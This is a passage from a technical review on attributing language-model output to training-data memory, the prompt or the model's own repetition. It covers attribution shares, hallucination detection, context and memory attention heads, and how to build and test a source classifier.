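| Total | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

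With the FFNs (0.20), the initial embedding (0.01) and LayerNorm (0.19), the seven shares add up to the final probability:

$$0.12 + 0.25 + 0.06 + 0.07 + 0.20 + 0.01 + 0.19 = 0.90$$

These values can't be fully divided among the three sources. The prompt would get 0.37 (query and document), the model's own output 0.13 (earlier output and current token) and its memory 0.20 (the FFNs), leaving 0.20 that belongs to none of them.

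### Detecting hallucinations with the shares

Lu and colleagues used the shares to detect hallucinations, which they defined as Sun and colleagues did. For each response, they averaged each share over each of 18 parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, and trained an ensemble of decision trees on the resulting 126 numbers. Part of speech matters because a large FFN share is normal for a word like "of" but more suspicious for a name. Without the division into parts of speech, F1 fell by 1.8 to 4.6 points on RAGTruth, a set of responses in which people had marked the hallucinations.

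The table gives AUCs for TPA, ReDeEP and NoVo, a detector that uses the sizes of attention heads' outputs. The second test set, Dolly, has only 100 examples.

| Test set and model | TPA | ReDeEP | NoVo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.787 | 0.746 | 0.761 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.868 | 0.824 | 0.851 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | 0.821 | 0.729 | 0.826 |
| RAGTruth, Mistral-7B | 0.910 | Not tested | 0.842 |
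| RAGTruth, Qwen3-8B | 0.824 | Not tested | 0.792 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-7B | 0.713 | 0.795 | 0.642 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-13B | 0.816 | 0.842 | 0.691 |
| Dolly, Llama-3-8B | 0.761 | 0.735 | 0.742 |

On RAGTruth, TPA did best on four of the five models. The Qwen result is less certain because its labels came from the language model Claude Opus 4.6, whose labels matched human labels on 82% of a separate set of responses.

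The ReDeEP figures for Dolly come from Sun and colleagues' paper. Lu and colleagues list much lower AUCs for ReDeEP, between 0.37 and 0.58, but these closely match the correlation coefficients in Sun and colleagues' results, not the AUCs. The same is true of the values they list for several older methods, including a negative AUC for one baseline, which is impossible. TPA is well ahead of ReDeEP on all three models with Lu and colleagues' values, but ReDeEP is ahead on two of the three with Sun and colleagues' AUCs.

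The RAGTruth results show that the shares help detect hallucinations, but not that they identify sources. A response can come from memory and still agree with the documents, or come from a misread document and contradict them. Because the seven shares add up to the token's probability, the classifier can also use the model's confidence, which Lu and colleagues count as an advantage. The scores don't measure how much of the detection depends on knowing where a token came from.

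The patterns also differed between models. A large LayerNorm share on numerals was a sign of hallucination in Llama-2-7B but of accuracy in Llama-2-13B. Any source classifier built on these shares would probably need separate training for each model. It would also be slow, since extracting the features took about 20 seconds per response on one A100 GPU.

### The exact total and the chosen shares

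The shares add up exactly to the token's probability, but this is little evidence that each share is right. The intermediate readings would cancel in the sum no matter which function produced them. Even if we replaced the unembedding matrix in $\Phi$ with random numbers, the shares would still add up to 0.90, because the LayerNorm term is defined as whatever is left over.

The shares depend heavily on how the hidden states are read, as LayerNorm's share shows. LayerNorm rescales a hidden state without reading any other token. In the toy example it gets 0.19, more than the query, because Lu and colleagues take every earlier reading from a state that has not been rescaled. If they applied LayerNorm before each reading, as in Sun and colleagues' form of the logit lens, the total would still be exact, but LayerNorm's share would vanish and the other six would change. In Lu and colleagues' tests,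 removing the LayerNorm features lowered F1 on Llama-3-8B by 5.8%, so the share is useful for detection even though it doesn't correspond to a source.

The order of the components also affects the result. Suppose attention and then an FFN each raise the log-odds of "seven" by 3. If the log-odds start at −4, the probability goes from 0.02 to 0.27 and then to 0.88, so attention gets 0.25 and the FFN gets 0.61. If they start at −1, the probability goes from 0.27 to 0.88 and then to 0.99, so attention gets 0.61 and the FFN gets only 0.11, even though each component changes the log-odds by the same amount as before. A component that acts when the token is already near-certain gets almost no credit. The order isn't arbitrary, since the model does run attention before the FFN, but it makes the shares hard to interpret when two sources support the same token.

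The division among heads has the weakest justification. Lu and colleagues show that a head's effect on the probability is roughly proportional to $\Delta z_i$. They use $e^{\Delta z_i}$ instead because dividing by the sum of the $\Delta z_i$ is unstable when that sum is near zero. The exponential is always positive, so a head that works against "seven" still gets credit for it when the layer as a whole raises its probability. It also spreads credit widely. In a layer of 32 heads, if one head adds 1 to the score and the others add nothing, the one that did all the work gets

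$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + 31} \approx 0.08$$

The other 31 heads get 92% of the layer's contribution, and their attention weights decide which sources it goes to.

Attention weights are a poor guide to influence. A head can attend strongly to a token and copy almost nothing from it, as often happens with attention sinks. In Lu and colleagues' layout, the query comes first, so it contains the usual sink and may get credit for attention that has little effect. A head's contribution to the score is a sum over the tokens it reads, with each token's value vector multiplied by its attention weight. Dividing the head's amount among the tokens according to these products would at least account for what the head copied.

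### When a share is not a source

Even perfectly calculated shares for the FFNs and the four groups of tokens wouldn't correspond to memory, prompt and repetition. FFNs work partly on material that heads have copied from the prompt. Sun and colleagues describe hidden states as the result of querying stored knowledge with the context, which makes the two hard to separate even in principle. Repetition neurons, for example, belong to the FFNs, so TPA would count their effect on a loop in the FFN share. Treating that share as memory would make a repeated line look partly recalled.

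TPA is just as likely to make the opposite error and credit the prompt for a fact recalled from the weights. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes heads that retrieve stored knowledge and add it to the residual stream. Suppose a user asks who gave the Gettysburg Address and supplies no document. A head might extract "Lincoln" while attending to the words "Gettysburg Address" in the question, and TPA would credit the query, although the query doesn't mention Lincoln. TPA also counts only the FFNs at the current position. If an FFN at an earlier position recalled "Lincoln" and a head then moved it to the current one, TPA would attribute the recalled fact to the prompt.

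A large share for earlier output also doesn't distinguish recitation of training data from repetition. To recite the Gettysburg Address, a model has to keep track of its place, which it does by reading the words it has just written. Dentan and colleagues found that for recalled passages the important attention weights linked each token to the few before it. TPA would count this attention as earlier output or current token, the same shares that should be large when a model is stuck in a loop.

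A token's position reliably shows whether it was in the prompt or the model wrote it, which Slonski's repetition probe can't show. Suppose a prompt contains a line twice, the model has added nine copies, and a copying head attends equally to the matching token in each. The prompt would get 2/11 of that head's contribution, or 18%, and the model's output would get 82%. But this split doesn't account for the model's first copy having come from the prompt.

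Lu and colleagues didn't test the shares on tokens with a known source, though they could have used AttriWiki, which gives the model only one usable source at a time. A classifier trained on the seven shares and AttriWiki's source labels might well identify the source, since it could learn which shares accompany recall in each model without assuming that the FFN share means memory. It would still need separate examples of loops, both natural and induced.

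### Heads that specialise in context or memory

If some attention heads handle only the prompt and others only memory, one could monitor those heads instead of dividing up the whole computation. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified heads that copy information from the input to the output. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found heads with opposite effects when a prompt contradicts the model's stored knowledge.

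Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, searched for both kinds more systematically. They gave three models questions with documents that contained a false answer, and kept track of which heads contributed when the model gave that answer. They did the same for questions without documents that the model answered correctly. To measure a head's contribution, they started from the answer's score and worked backwards through the network, dividing the score among the components at each step. For each head, they then compared the average contribution $R$ in the two conditions:

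$$D = \mathbb{E}_{\text{document}}\big[R(y_{\text{false}})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{no document}}\big[R(y_{\text{true}})\big]$$

The 100 heads with the highest $D$ were labeled "in-context heads" and the 100 with the lowest were labeled "parametric heads". Each group was about 10% to 15% of a model's heads.

In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off 20 heads of the relevant kind lowered performance by 14% to 64%, depending on the task, and switching off 100 lowered it by 44% to 69%. Switching off random heads made little difference, which confirmed that the chosen heads mattered. The effects also appeared on a second set of questions not used to choose the heads. Switching off parametric heads barely affected answers based on a document, and slightly improved them when the document was false.

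TPA uses attention weights, but a large attention weight seems to be a much weaker sign of influence than a contribution traced from the answer. Kahardipraja and colleagues also ranked heads with an older method based on attention weights alone. Removing 100 of the heads it chose did about as much damage as removing 20 of their own in-context heads.

But $D$ doesn't measure how cleanly heads divide into two kinds, because a head that contributes heavily in both conditions has a $D$ near zero and ends up on neither list. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, report that highly influential heads do contribute to memory and context at the same time. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), they also found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. A classifier that monitored a fixed list of heads could then fail on a document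 that contradicted the model a little more or less than the classifier's training examples did.

Another 2025 study, *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models*, supports the idea of separate heads. It trained a probe to detect whether a hidden state contains information about any entity the experimenter marks, and used it to follow entities from layer to layer. Knowledge from the prompt and knowledge from memory moved between tokens through separate sets of heads. When the two conflicted, traces of both remained across the layers. When they agreed, their contributions gradually added up, and the total determined the effect on the output.

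These findings may be less contradictory than they look, because the studies define specialised heads differently. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) compared heads that copy tokens with heads that control how much attention goes to relevant passages. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top 20 heads of each kind had only 5 in common. Two research groups could therefore publish lists of "context heads" for the same model that share few heads.

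The result about accumulation matters most for text like the Gettysburg Address, which may be in both the prompt and the training data. If the hidden state contains both contributions, choosing one label would discard information, and a classifier that reported an amount for each would be more accurate. Kahardipraja and colleagues trained a probe on their retrieval heads to find where in the supplied text an answer came from, though they call the results preliminary. Such a probe could estimate the prompt's contribution but not the contribution from memory.

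### Tracing influence between features

Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, could address some of TPA's problems. The researchers train a substitute for the FFNs made of learned features, much like those of a sparse autoencoder. For one prompt and one output token, they then estimate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the output. This gives a network of paths from the input tokens to the output.

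For the question about who gave the Gettysburg Address, a graph could show what made an FFN promote "Lincoln". One path might start at the word "Lincoln" in a supplied document and pass through a feature that strengthens copied names. Another might start at "Gettysburg Address" in the question and reach a feature for Lincoln without going through any token that names him. TPA would include both effects in the FFN share, while the graph would separate them. Researchers could then suppress the features on one path to check whether the answer depended on it.

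A graph would still need a rule for what counts as memory, because its paths begin at the context's tokens, while stored knowledge is in the connections. One possible rule is to count a path as memory if it leads to information that is not in the context. That would work for "Lincoln", but it is harder to apply to a recited speech, where almost every word depends on the words before it.

The method also holds the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. A graph can therefore show that a head carried "Lincoln" from the document, but not why the head attended to the document. The substitute features reproduce the FFNs only approximately, so part of the influence on a token may go through error terms that nobody can interpret.

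## Tests a three-way classifier would have to pass

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a classifier that uses internal signals to distinguish between training data, the prompt and repetition as sources of a model's output. Slonski's probes cover memorisation and repetition but can't tell the prompt from the model's own output. Brink and colleagues and *Memory vs. Context?* both label answers as coming from memory or the prompt, but have no label for repetition.

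*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) gives each token separate scores for the nearby words, the input and the earlier output. These resemble the scores a three-way classifier would need, but all three measure memorisation. A high input score means that words in the input triggered an association the model had learned in training, not that the model copied from the input.

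Anyone who builds a three-way classifier will have to decide what it should output and how to test it, without an existing example to follow.

### One label or three scores

A classifier can give each token one exclusive label, or it can give each source its own score. Suppose that a probe computes a raw score $z_k$ for each source $k$. The two designs turn it into

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad s_k = \sigma(z_k)$$

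The values $p_k$ add up to one, and the classifier outputs the source with the largest value. Each $s_k$ lies between 0 and 1 regardless of the others, so several, or none, can be high at once.

Suppose the raw scores are 3 for memory, 3 for the prompt, −3 for repetition and −3 for anything else. The exclusive design gives memory and the prompt 0.499 each. Raw scores of 0, 0, −6 and −6 give the same result, because $p_k$ depends only on the differences between the scores. But the evidence for memory and the prompt is strong in the first case and weak in the second. Scoring each source separately preserves this difference, giving them 0.95 each in the first case and 0.5 each in the second.

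Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, found a similar problem in real models. An earlier method treated the choice between memory and context as a position along one direction in the hidden state. They applied it to questions where the supplied text supported the model's stored answer, added to it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The positions for these cases overlapped and averaged close to zero. They then learned two perpendicular directions, $u_c$ for context and $u_p$ for memory, and measured the hidden state $h$ along each:

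$$c = |u_c^{\top} h|, \qquad p = |u_p^{\top} h|$$

As a test, they set $c$ and $p$ to chosen values while the model answered. In 83% to 96% of cases, the model gave the same answer as when they told it to use its memory, the text or both. This is good evidence that the two directions affect which source a model follows, though the study does not include a direction for repetition.

Islam and colleagues mostly report $p/(p+c)$ and $c/(p+c)$, which lose the advantage of separate scores because they add up to one. The differences between responses were also small. On Llama-3.1-8B, memory's share averaged 0.54 in responses with hallucinations and 0.51 in the others, a difference that would be hard to use on a single response.

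A classifier that assigns only one label also needs a rule for output that could have come from more than one source. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, had a language model label groups of neurons by function, with instructions to label a group that supplies a name as copying if the name is in the prompt, and as factual recall only if it isn't. Applied to a model with the Gettysburg Address in its prompt, that rule would label a recitation of the speech as copying even if the model produced it from memory.

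Because an output can draw on more than one source, a separate score for each source is better than a single label. Separate scores keep information that a label would lose, and anyone who needs a label can still pick the highest score. If the classifier has a record of which tokens the user supplied, it could use one score for memory and one for copying, then divide the copying score between the prompt and the model's own text according to where the copied tokens are.

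### From token scores to a passage

Averaging the token scores over a response would miss short recitations. Suppose a model writes 400 tokens, of which 35 are a recited line from the Gettysburg Address. If the memory score is 0.95 on those tokens and 0.02 on the rest, the average is only 0.10.

Flagging a response whenever a single token has a high memory score would cause too many false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of ordinary tokens and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 400 tokens is $1 - 0.99^{400}$, or about 98%. It would be better to flag only responses with a run of high scores, for example 20 tokens in a row. Errors tend to cluster in practice, so developers would need to set the run length using whole responses.

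Long runs of text are the wrong unit for classifying a phone number, though, because only a few digits matter. The most useful result would probably be a list of stretches, each with its own scores. For copied stretches, it should also identify the first copy, which may have its own source.

### A test set that crosses the sources

To find out what a classifier detects, researchers need the same text in every combination of three conditions: whether the model has memorised it, whether it appears in the prompt, and whether the model writes it once or repeatedly. Each combination determines which source or sources could have produced the text. When the model repeats the text, these are the possible sources of the later copies.

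| Memorised | In the prompt | Written once | Written in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Memory | Repetition, perhaps with memory |
| Yes | Yes | Memory, prompt or both | Any combination of the three |
| No | Yes | Prompt | Prompt, repetition or both |
| No | No | Other | Repetition |

Only four of the eight cells have a single known source. Researchers could train the classifier on those four and test it on the other four, where it should detect more than one source by scoring each source separately.

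Comparing a text when it is memorised with the same text when it is not requires two versions of the model. Researchers could invent several hundred speeches, toss a coin for each one, and train a copy of the model on the speeches that came up heads until it could recite them. They could then toss again for each speech and train a second copy the same way. Because chance decides which speeches each copy memorises, their wording can't predict the label. This removes the differences in date and style behind the dispute over WikiMIA.

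This kind of extra training may leave different traces from original training, so the test set should also include passages that a model memorised naturally. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) shows one way to choose them. It sorted Pythia passages by whether the model could reproduce them and how many copies the training data contained, took 32 from each of the four groups, and filtered out text with repeated substrings.

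*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) has a clean example for the prompt-only cell. It gave models a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The weights can't predict random tokens, so a model that predicts the second block well must be copying the first. But random tokens look nothing like a real document, so this cell also needs invented letters and reports.

The cells with cycles are necessary because a score that works on ordinary text can fail when a model is looping, due to the model's high confidence. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a token-confidence score averaged 0.91 to 0.92 in the second half of wrong answers that had degenerated into loops, compared with 0.82 to 0.85 for correct answers.

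The test set needs both text that researchers give the model to read and text that the model writes freely. A model won't write a speech that it hasn't memorised and doesn't have in its prompt, so researchers would have to supply the words. Text that a model writes itself is usually more predictable, and *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that hidden states over generated text had a different structure from those over prompts. A probe trained only on supplied text might therefore fail on real output.

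### What belongs in "other"

Much of a model's output, such as grammatical endings, closing brackets, arithmetic results and new sentences, is not recited from training data, copied from the prompt or repeated from the model's own earlier text. A classifier with only three labels would still have to assign every word, including common ones like "the", to one of those sources.

Shilov and colleagues' results give a rough idea of this variety. They looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly worked together across ten million prompts, then tested whether the model's predictions on new prompts depended on these groups. A group explained the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with about 3% for shuffled groups. Among the explained prompts whose groups had a label, 31% involved common phrases such as "each other", 19% formatting and 15% grammar.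 Only 2.9% involved retrieval and computation, a class that combines copying from the prompt, factual recall and arithmetic.

That 2.9% is not an estimate of how often models recall or copy, because the method left about 90% of prompts unexplained and finds frequent behaviour more easily than rare behaviour. Shilov and colleagues also warn that the labels may be inaccurate. Still, the figure suggests that the "other" class has to be broad.

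This class should also include hard cases that resemble the three sources, such as a paraphrase of the supplied document or a numbered list that anyone could continue. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples of predictable strings, such as the variable names "t30", "t31", "t32". Models reproduced these strings perfectly by the paper's measure of learning from training, but its upper estimate of how well a model could reproduce them from context alone was also perfect.

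### Deciding which texts the model has memorised

The test set's labels depend on how researchers test for memorisation. Fan, Zhuang and Li compared three tests in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (June 2026). They use "probe" to mean a test of the model's predictions or output, not a classifier on its activations.

Researchers taught Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, made-up 16-character codes, each inside a fixed sentence. They then trained the model further on data without the codes and used three tests to check whether its memory of them had changed. The first test averaged the loss over the first 20 tokens of the sentence, the second averaged it over the code alone, and the third checked whether the model still wrote the code exactly. A rise in loss suggests forgetting. The table shows the three cases in which the tests disagreed.

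| Case | Change in loss, first 20 tokens | Change in loss, code only | Codes written exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on screenshots | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | Fell from 100% to 88% |
| Further training on refusals of harmful requests | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | Stayed at 100% |
| Codes only partly learned at first | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | Stayed at 0% |

In the first case, the damage was to the last token of the code, which came after the first 20 tokens, so the 20-token test missed it. In the second, about 99% of the change was in the fixed words before the code, so the same test gave a false alarm. The third case is ambiguous because the loss fell over the part of the code within the first 20 tokens but rose over the code as a whole.

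Even exact recall wasn't fully decisive. In the first case, the most probable output was wrong in 7 of 60 attempts, but when Fan and colleagues also sampled 15 other outputs each time, the right code appeared in 58 of 60. They picked the three cases after seeing their results, used only 20 codes of each type, and didn't reproduce the same patterns in two smaller models. Their study shows that the choice of test can change the conclusion, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

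For the crossed test set, a text should count as memorised only if the model can reproduce it exactly and its loss is low on the part that matters. Fan and colleagues also recommend including decoys, such as a similar code that the model never saw. Researchers could score the classifier separately on texts where the tests disagree. They shouldn't just discard these texts, because that would leave only the easy cases.

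### Checking whether the probe reads the text or the model

Text-only baselines can show whether the wording alone predicts the source label. They should include a string search of the prompt, a cycle detector and a test of whether the model can give the answer from memory, because AttriWiki's known names are a confound of this kind.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) shows why the comparison should include misleading examples. Its probes used Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states to predict which abilities a query required. They labelled 94% of ordinary queries correctly on every aspect, but a classifier that counted short word sequences reached 86%. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, the probes' accuracy fell to 60% and the text classifiers' to 36–39%. The probes evidently detected more than the wording, but their accuracy on ordinary queries depended heavily on it. For source labels,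 misleading examples could include an original speech in biblical style, or a document that contains the right name in an unrelated sentence.

Control labels test how well a probe can score when the labels have nothing to do with the output's source. Researchers can shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including any selection of neurons or directions, a step Yu and colleagues did not repeat. They can also give each distinct word a random label, so that, for example, "seven" always counts as "memory" and "nation" as "prompt". If the probe predicts these labels well on new passages, it can memorise vocabulary, which may partly explain its score on the real labels.

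A stricter baseline is another model that reads the same text. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, April 2026) used this design to study whether a model's hidden states predict if its answer will be correct. The study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. For each model, the researchers trained one probe on its own hidden states at the end of the question and others on the other models' hidden states, all with the same labels.

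On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had no reliable advantage. Both models were right or both were wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe could do well by detecting whether a question was hard for models in general.

Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the factual questions, a model's own hidden states now predicted its correctness better than the other model's did in all nine comparisons, but they closed only about 5% of the gap to a perfect AUC. For example, if the other model's probe scored 0.50, closing 5% of the gap would raise that to 0.525. The advantage appeared from about layers 10 to 15 on, which would fit with each model retrieving its own stored facts. There was no advantage on the mathematics problems. The study is correlational, so it doesn't show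 that the models used this information.

A memorisation probe could be tested the same way, using passages that one model can recite and another can't. The Gettysburg Address would be useless, because nearly every model has memorised it and a probe on any of them might recognise it. Ashuach and colleagues trained on all questions and used the disagreements only for testing, because a probe trained only on disagreements could learn to reverse the other model's result. With the two sets of coin tosses described above, one copy's memory doesn't predict the other's, so a probe on the wrong copy should score at chance. A higher score would reveal a flaw in the test.

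The classifier should also work on kinds of text left out of its training. If it was trained on speeches and licences, researchers could test it on recipes, computer code and dialogue. They could also test it on new kinds of loops, because a probe trained on repeated sentences may miss a list that keeps counting upwards.

### Testing the labels by intervention

A probe could pass all these checks and still detect information that the model doesn't use. To test a "prompt" label, researchers can stop the model from attending to the passage it supposedly copied. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) did this with names. When the model could attend to the words around a name but not to the name itself, it mostly wrote a wrong name or none. But it could still write the right name if the surrounding words gave a description closely associated with that name.

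Shilov and colleagues measured two effects of an intervention with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. If $p$ is the model's normal prediction, $p^{-C}$ its prediction without a group of neurons $C$, and $p^{C}$ its prediction when only that group and a few always-active neurons remain in the same layers, then

$$\mathrm{necessity} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^{-C}), \qquad \mathrm{sufficiency} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^{C})$$

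The first had to be at least 0.7 and the second at most 0.2. One group of seven neurons met both thresholds for copying a file name. After a sentence about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the model predicted "Delta", but without these neurons it predicted "location".

Removing one component at a time can be misleading. Six neurons help Llama-3.1-8B choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". With the rest of their layers switched off, removing any one of the six left the divergence at 0.06 to 0.07, but removing all six raised it to about 4.6. In the copying group, however, removing a single neuron raised it from 0.05 to 7.37. If switching off one head or neuron leaves a recitation intact, other components may have compensated for the loss.

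Tests that intervene on the model also need controls. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* compared the effects of removing copying heads and removing the same number of other heads, in the same layers or elsewhere. Similarly, pushing the hidden state along a source classifier's "memory" direction should change recitation more than an equally strong push in a random direction, and should leave copying largely unchanged.

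### When recitation is rare

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time if what it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 outputs are recited, and that a detector catches 95% of recited outputs and correctly clears 95% of the rest. It flags 950 of the 1,000 recited outputs, but also 5% of the other 99,000, which is 4,950. Its precision, the share of flagged outputs that really are recited, is

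$$\frac{950}{950 + 4{,}950} \approx 16\%$$

On a test set with equal numbers of recited and other outputs, the same detector would have a precision of 95%. Accuracy would also hide the problem, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right on 99% of the 100,000 outputs.

To reach a precision of 90% while still catching 950 recitations, the detector could wrongly flag only about 106 of the other outputs, or roughly 0.1%. Measuring such a low rate takes a large test set, because a test on 1,000 outputs that aren't recitations would produce only about one false alarm, too few for a reliable estimate.

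A search of the training corpus could easily remove some false alarms. If it found no match for 80% of the 4,950 wrongly flagged outputs and matched all 950 recited ones, precision would rise to 49%. The remaining errors would be harder to remove, such as common phrases that are in the corpus but that the model didn't need to memorise.

The rates also depend on how the model is used. In a chatbot that answers from company documents, most facts should come from the prompt, so answers from memory may be rare and hard to flag without many false alarms. Developers therefore need to set a separate threshold for each source, using outputs from the system they plan to monitor.

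### Access and transfer

A probe applies only to the model it was trained on, since another model's hidden states have different dimensions and meanings. Signals of repetition may also differ between models. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) recorded which token each model produced in response to each repeated token in its vocabulary. These responses identified the model's family 83% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. Reducing numerical precision changed the responses less than changing the training data did, so a developer who retrains a model should probably retrain and retest the probe.

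The probe also needs activations, which only someone running the model can record. Users of a commercial model usually receive only its text and perhaps some token probabilities. They could feed the text to an open model and read that model's hidden states. This might work for loops and copies of the prompt, which are visible in the text, but the open model may have memorised different passages. Ashuach and colleagues' results suggest that a second model works least well on facts where the two models differ, and a memory label would be most useful for those facts.

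Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Ashuach and colleagues also tested a model with 32 billion. On questions where the models disagreed, its own hidden states still had an advantage in two of the three factual question sets. That result is encouraging, but it comes from only one larger model and a different task. Nobody has shown that probes for memorisation or repetition work equally well on the largest commercial systems.

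Those systems also produce text in more complicated ways. A reasoning model may recall a fact from training in its working, then copy it into the answer. This repeats the model's own output without being a loop. The model may also run a web search and add the results to its context. A classifier for such a system would have to distinguish ordinary reuse of earlier text from getting stuck in a loop, and trace each copied statement back to where it first appeared.
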